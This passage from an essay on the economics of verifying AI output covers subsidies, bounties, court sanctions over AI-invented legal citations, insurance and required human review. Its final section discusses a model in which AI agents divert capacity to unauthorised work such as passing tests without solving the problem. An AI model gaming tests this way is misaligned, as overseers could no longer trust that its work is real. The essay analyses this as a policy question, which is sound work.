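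This suggests that a firm should require a full check or leave out the claimed error rate, instead of adding a warning. In another test, the reviewer was told nothing about the drafter's record and checked every line of all 20 drafts. But those drafts had no errors, and drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, so an AI check can also cost more than it saves.

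The experiment was small, with 540 sessions. It used one reviewer model, one kind of brief and planted errors, and the reviewer followed costs written into its instructions. Other AI reviewers may respond differently to a wrong error rate.

### Summaries that repeat the AI's mistakes

When there are too many research papers to check, readers can ask an AI to summarise them. Kuhle models a summary that reports the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. Each careful paper is right with probability *a*, independently of the others. A share *s* of papers copy the same AI's answer, so they are all right or all wrong together.

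When the AI is wrong, only careful papers can be right, and they make up a share *a* × (1 − *s*) of the total. They form a majority only if

*s* < 1 − 1 / (2*a*)

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. Below that limit, a summary of a large literature is almost certain to be right, because the independent errors cancel out. Above it, the summary is right only as often as the AI, so if the AI is right 90% of the time, the summary's error rate jumps from almost zero to 10%, and everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes.

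AI referees lower the limit. In Kuhle's model, they accept every paper that agrees with the AI but only a share *r* of those that disagree. The limit becomes

1 − 1 / (*a* × (1 + *r*))

With *a* at 80%, an AI referee that accepts half of the dissenting papers lowers the limit from 37.5% to 16.7%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes even when no paper was written with AI, because the referee has rejected most of the papers that contradict them. Kuhle proposes that summaries also draw on papers that no referee has filtered, which would restore the 37.5% limit.

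The result depends on referees judging papers by their agreement with the AI. A referee that could follow a proof or rerun an analysis would accept correct dissenting papers more often than wrong ones. Cunningham argues that good AI referees would help researchers without a reputation. Both predictions could hold in different fields, depending on whether an AI can test a finding or only compare it with what it has learned.

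### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proof is one way to avoid shared errors. In formal verification, a person or an AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if the AI writing the proof makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI can try again.

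This matters most when a proof is too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than ten working years to read at ten lines a minute.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same approach to widely used software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs were 180 million lines long, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

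A test covers only the inputs someone tries, while a proof can cover every input within its limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 test programs built from software libraries. The proofs show that each compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes.

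The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it depends on how well that model matches a real machine. It doesn't cover other ways of using the libraries. It also doesn't show that their output is correct, so an image-decoding library could turn every picture upside down without violating the guarantee.

People therefore still have to check the specification, which says what the proof must show. Reading it is usually much quicker than reading the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one sentence to state, although a reader also has to check that the Lean version means the same thing. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes an online registry where software checks the proofs and human experts sign off on the specifications.

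Checking a specification can be worth much more than checking a single output, because people can reuse the specification. Suppose an expert takes ten hours to check one, and an AI then writes 1,000 versions of a program, each with a proof that it meets the specification. The expert's work comes to 36 seconds per version. But a mistake in the specification affects all 1,000 versions. And if many firms rely on the same specification, each has a reason to leave the checking to somebody else.

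## Should checking be subsidised or required, and who should pay?

When everyone leaves the checking to somebody else, governments, courts and insurers can pay for checks, charge somebody for errors, or make checks compulsory. How much they need to intervene depends on how much of the loss from an error already falls on the person who could check.

### How large a subsidy would have to be

In Lijo's main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to put right if it escapes. An analyst who bears all 600 minutes keeps checking until the error rate falls below 0.85%. Suppose instead that the analyst bears only 30 of them, and clients and colleagues bear the other 570. The analyst's stopping rate is then

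5 / (30 − 10) = 25%

At an error rate of 10%, this analyst checks nothing. Each draft then wastes an average of 60 minutes, of which the analyst loses only three. A 12.3-minute check would minimise the combined loss to everyone, cutting it to 18.3 minutes per draft.

Now suppose a sponsor pays a share *s* of the analyst's checking time. The stopping rate becomes

(1 − *s*) × 5 / (30 − 10)

To bring this down to 0.85%, the sponsor has to pay for about 97% of the time. The table shows what other subsidies achieve when the AI's error rate is 10%.

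| Share of checking time the sponsor pays for | Analyst's stopping rate | Checking time per draft | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total time lost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | None | 100 | 60.0 minutes |
| 50% | 12.5% | None | 100 | 60.0 minutes |
| 80% | 5% | 3.5 minutes | 50 | 34.0 minutes |
| 90% | 2.5% | 6.9 minutes | 25 | 22.7 minutes |
| 96.6% | 0.85% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
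| 99% | 0.25% | 18.4 minutes | 2.5 | 20.9 minutes |

Paying for half of the analyst's checking time achieves nothing, because the analyst still has no reason to start, while paying for 99% makes the analyst check for too long. If the sponsor also pays for repairs, the right share is 95%, because the analyst then bears 5% of both the costs and the loss.

If the analyst has to pay for the other 570 minutes, the analyst gains exactly as much from checking as society does, and nobody has to measure checking time.

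### Why liability often falls short

Liability works this well only if victims notice the error, trace it to the analyst and collect the damages. If they do this for one escaped error in five, damages of 570 minutes add only 114 minutes to the analyst's expected loss, and the stopping rate falls to 3.7% instead of 0.85%. Getting it down to 0.85% would take damages five times as large, or more than 47 hours of work for each error. But even partial liability makes a subsidy cheaper, because the sponsor would have to pay for 77% of the checking time instead of 97%.

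*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models two further limits. Clients pursue a claim only if it is worth the trouble, and a firm cannot credibly promise to pay more than clients could collect from it. The first limit rules out most claims over chatbot answers, because a reader who loses a minute to a wrong answer will not sue, even if a million readers each lose a minute.

Full liability can also make victims careless. A client who expects compensation for every error has less reason to check the figures, even if the client could spot a mistake faster than anyone else.

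### Subsidies for time, tools and audits

The German breast screening programme in effect subsidises checking time by paying for two readings of every scan. Readings are easy to count, but the minutes an analyst spends checking are harder to verify. With a 97% subsidy, the analyst could claim an hour for ten minutes of checking, and the sponsor would find it hard to prove the claim false.

A sponsor could instead pay for tools that make checking faster. If a tool cuts the average time to find an error from five minutes to 30 seconds, the analyst who bears 30 of the 600 minutes keeps checking until the error rate falls to 2.5%. For drafts that start with an error rate of 10%, this reduces the total time lost to 16.4 minutes per draft, which is less than the best possible without the tool. But if a tool only halves the search time, the analyst stops at 12.5%, which is above the starting rate,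 and so still wouldn't check.

The non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for comparing AI-written legal work with real court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Free tools matter most to people who represent themselves in court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that an AI can invent a case.

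Checking whether a case exists is much easier than checking whether it supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested AI models on the harder question. Each model saw a passage from a court opinion and had to choose what an earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had removed the right answer, so the model should have chosen "none of these". Six models that generate text chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of these passages. The most cautious of four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. It also rejected 26% of the right answers when present.

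Accepting the best text model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations, but a person still had to check the answers on which the models disagreed. The best text model cost 66 cents per 1,000 questions, and one decision model was about as accurate for 1.2 cents. A subsidy would therefore do more for human checking than for AI checks, which already cost very little.

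Tool subsidies can also outlast their usefulness, as insurers' payments for computer-aided detection in mammography did.

The case for public money is strongest where one check serves many people, as in the volunteer's dilemma. In open-source software, for example, huge numbers of users rely on code that a few maintainers look after. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid such maintainers since 2022. The main difficulty is choosing what to fund, since some of the money will pay for work that large companies would have paid for anyway.

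Catalini and colleagues propose a "White Hat" subsidy for independent specialists who test widely used AI systems and publish what they find. They also want governments to fund research on how AI models work internally, computing power for universities, and simulated practice for people who would once have learned to check work by doing junior jobs. None of the subsidies they propose would pay firms to check their own outputs.

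They argue for public funding because records of rare failures help everyone but give a competitive advantage to whoever keeps them secret. If one firm discovers an error and tells nobody, other firms repeat it. They therefore propose public test sets and registries of outcomes, and in critical sectors they would require firms to use compatible formats for audits and incident reports. They concede that the White Hat subsidy may not work. It depends on defenders finding and publishing problems before attackers can exploit them, which is hard to guarantee when both read the same reports.

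### Bounties for errors found

A bounty pays only for errors found, so the sponsor doesn't have to observe anyone's effort. If a check costs $5 and finds every error, a $500 bounty makes checking worthwhile when 1% of outputs contain errors. At 0.1%, the bounty has to be $5,000, but the sponsor pays it a tenth as often, so the average payment stays at $5 per check. But bonuses for correct outputs become more expensive as errors become rarer.

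AI has made it much cheaper to send in bad reports. If the bounty is 500 dollars and writing a report takes 200 dollars' worth of a person's time, sending it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 40% chance of being right. If an AI can write the report for 5 dollars, the threshold falls to 1%. Maintainers who spend half an hour on each report could then spend 50 hours finding one real problem.

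The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than one in 20 of the previous year's reports had described a real vulnerability.

A deposit that the sender loses if the report is wrong would discourage weak reports. In the example, a 50-dollar deposit raises the break-even chance of being right from 1% to 10%. But it could also put off skilled people who cannot spare the money or who doubt that the maintainers will judge them fairly.

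Courts sometimes create something like a bounty for checking when they make a careless lawyer cover the other side's costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered false AI citations. The judge noted that those lawyers had already tried to collect the money and got the "runaround".

Lawyers have a reason to look for errors in their opponents' briefs even without an award, but nobody has the same reason to check the references in a scientific paper. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that AI had invented at least 146,932 of them in 2025. Journals and the sites that host draft papers had caught only a fraction of these.

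### What penalties have done about invented citations

Courts have punished lawyers for AI-invented citations since 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. This is one of the few areas where outsiders can see penalties being applied. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. The database includes warnings as well as punishments, and is not meant to cover every false citation.

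The database had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Most cases do not end in a fine. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of 587 American cases involving lawyers, 158 (27%) listed a payment and 116 (20%) listed a professional sanction. The median payment was 3,000 dollars and the largest was about 110,000, but these payments include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Langham's (2026) figures also include people who represented themselves.

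| | 2025 | 2026, to late July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 524 | 668 |
| Ended in a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Led to a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to sanctions, so the drop in both percentages may be smaller than it looks.

Fines of this size give lawyers little reason to check. Suppose 2% of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented citation and courts notice half of them. If 27% of those cases end in a payment of 3,000 dollars, a lawyer who skips the check expects to pay about 8 dollars per brief. Looking up every citation could easily take an hour. If that hour is worth 300 dollars, getting caught would have to cost the lawyer 30,000 dollars to make the check worthwhile. A suspension or a lost client can cost that much, so lawyers who check probably do it more to protect their careers than to avoid fines.

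Penalties also vary greatly between courts. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that merely reminded a lawyer to be careful, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Penalties are more predictable in Oregon, because its Court of Appeals has a schedule for them. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that a brief with at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations should have drawn a penalty of at least $16,500, but the court capped it at $10,000 because the lawyer had adopted new checking procedures.

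Judges often reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes. In one case that Vaquill describes, a court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. Leniency weakens the incentive to check beforehand, but it encourages lawyers to correct errors before a judge relies on them.

Some lawyers cannot pay a larger fine. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer over four invented cases and other violations. She already owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Another fine would make little difference to someone with debts of that size, but a suspension would stop them from filing more briefs.

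When a lawyer does not check AI output, the court has to do much of the work. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the judges had to verify every citation themselves and made the lawyers pay the other side's legal fees.

### Have the cases fallen?

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Use of AI has probably grown meanwhile, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented content may have fallen faster than the number of cases.

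In the UK, by contrast, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed and suspected cases by late October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier in Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. Some of the increase may be older cases that Lee had not found before.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If the threat of professional sanctions were the main cause, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving people who represent themselves. There is little sign that they did. In Langham's figures, lawyers accounted for 40% of cases in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026, and in Vaquill's October count they made up 39% of all American cases. This is a weak test, because courts also penalise people without lawyers, and most of the decline came after July.

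*Who Checks the Citations?* reports that courts imposed heavier sanctions after finding that lighter ones had not deterred people. The lighter sanctions may have failed partly because some lawyers believe they have already checked. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the AI to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more. He believed the AI's output was accurate, so a larger fine might not have changed his mind.

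Of the 2,203 cases in the database when Demir wrote, 933 involved a real source cited for something it didn't support. Courts probably miss more of these errors than citations of invented cases, because someone has to read the source to find them. If penalties and better AI mainly remove invented citations, the number of recorded cases will fall faster than the number of errors.

### What insurance adds

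Insurance can make liability more effective by ensuring that victims get paid. Insurers can also reward good checking with lower premiums. Bauer reports that in 2026 insurers had begun to sell AI liability cover with limits of more than ten million dollars per organisation, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January.

Bauer asks whether such cover helps clients find firms whose staff can still catch the AI's errors. A client can learn little about this from a finished report, because the AI makes every firm's reports fluent. But a skilled firm can promise compensation for errors, knowing it will pay out less often than an unskilled firm would. The promise is convincing if it would be too expensive for an unskilled firm to copy.

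If an insurer covers most of the promise without examining the firm's checking, it charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium. The insured part of the promise then tells clients nothing. In Bauer's model, the amount that does distinguish skilled firms is at most

*W* + (1 + *λ*) × *a* × *K*

Here *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *λ* is the insurer's mark-up on expected losses, and *a* is the chance that an audit reveals how skilled the firm is.

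Suppose the firm has $1 million, the insurer has $10 million and the mark-up is 20%. Without audits, the informative amount is $1 million, the same as with no insurance. If audits reveal the firm's skill half the time, the informative amount rises to $7 million. Suppose also that in 1% of jobs the AI makes an error that clients can prove, and that skilled staff catch half of these errors while unskilled staff catch none. The promise then costs an unskilled firm $5,000 more per job than a skilled one without audits, and $35,000 more with audits.

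Insurance without audits can discourage firms from keeping their staff in practice. If an insurer charges every firm in a profession for the average risk, skilled firms subsidise unskilled ones. Audits remove this subsidy, but if clients learn what the auditors found, they no longer need the firm's promise. Bauer has no data on actual policies, so it is unclear how much insurers' audits reveal.

Catalini and colleagues would require companies that deploy highly autonomous AI agents to have liability insurance or enough capital to cover the harm their agents might do. They accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, and say that insurers can't set sensible premiums without standard incident reports and records of what agents did. The researchers would also give some legal protection to systems that are easier to oversee, for example because they have independent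 audits and a way to undo mistakes.

### Required human review

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the right skills, training and authority. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing. Amendments agreed in 2026 delay these duties until December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

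The usual criticism of required review is that the reviewer may sign without checking. American courts have already seen this with local counsel, lawyers based in the area who work on a case with colleagues from elsewhere. AFP reports that a Mississippi judge fined four lawyers $8,000 in total and warned against acting as a "rubberstamp" when serving as local counsel. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. If courts routinely accept a late draft as an excuse, local counsel will have less reason to insist on time to read.

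Regulators can make a reviewer's signature mean more by requiring evidence of the check, such as whether the reviewer caught planted errors or which sources they opened. A rule that requires only that a person be involved can also waste a great deal of time, because it applies equally to AI with an error rate of 0.1% and AI with an error rate of 10%.

Lawmakers and courts disagree about whether lawyers need special rules on AI. Demir reports that California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that their sources exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed making anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations. According to Vaquill, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but rejected a rule on certifying AI use. Lawyers are already responsible for whatever they sign, so a new rule may do little more than remind them of that.

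Governments can regulate the AI instead of the person who reviews it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) compares three ways to do this in a model with two AI providers. Each can offer a reliable system or a faster, cheaper one, and only some users understand evidence of reliability. Suppose reliability is worth 10 dollars to each user, slower answers are worth 2 dollars less, and the reliable system costs 3 dollars more per user to run. Switching a user to the reliable system then creates a net gain of 5 dollars. But if only 30% of users understand the evidence, users on average see the reliable system as 1 dollar better, which is less than the extra cost of running it.

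Certification helps in this model by raising the number of users who understand the evidence. If 60% did, users would on average value the reliable system at 4 dollars more than the unreliable one, enough to cover its extra cost. Liability makes the unreliable system more expensive to offer, whether or not users understand the evidence. A minimum standard bans that system, even for people who want quick answers to unimportant questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these policies are not interchangeable. A ban makes more sense where every use is high-stakes, and certification where users can learn to read it.

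### Could firms already verify too much?

The argument for intervention so far assumes that people check too little, which may be wrong for firms that supervise their own AI agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* explains why, using a model in which an agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem. Verification makes the unauthorised task less rewarding.

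If one firm verifies more, it gets more useful work from its agent. If all firms do, they also compete for the same workers and push up wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so verification achieves less than each owner expected.

The shared risk in the model is a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output and becomes more likely as agents do more unauthorised work. Each owner ignores their effect on this risk. More verification would reduce it, but the benefit may not outweigh the effect on wages. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification works better. The agents then have less capacity but use a larger share of it for useful work, so output stays about the same while the risk falls.

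This is a good objection to subsidising all verification, but it doesn't apply to every kind of error. The model leaves out clients who suffer from a firm's mistakes, so it is of little use in the case of the analyst who bears 30 of the 600 minutes. The rest of the loss falls on people who have no part in the decision, so the case for liability or a subsidy remains.

For firms that run their own agents, the result supports funding verification through a charge on AI capacity, which would shift spending from capacity to verification. The charge would need careful design, because in the paper's two-industry example a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it is applied in one industry but worse off if it is applied in the other.
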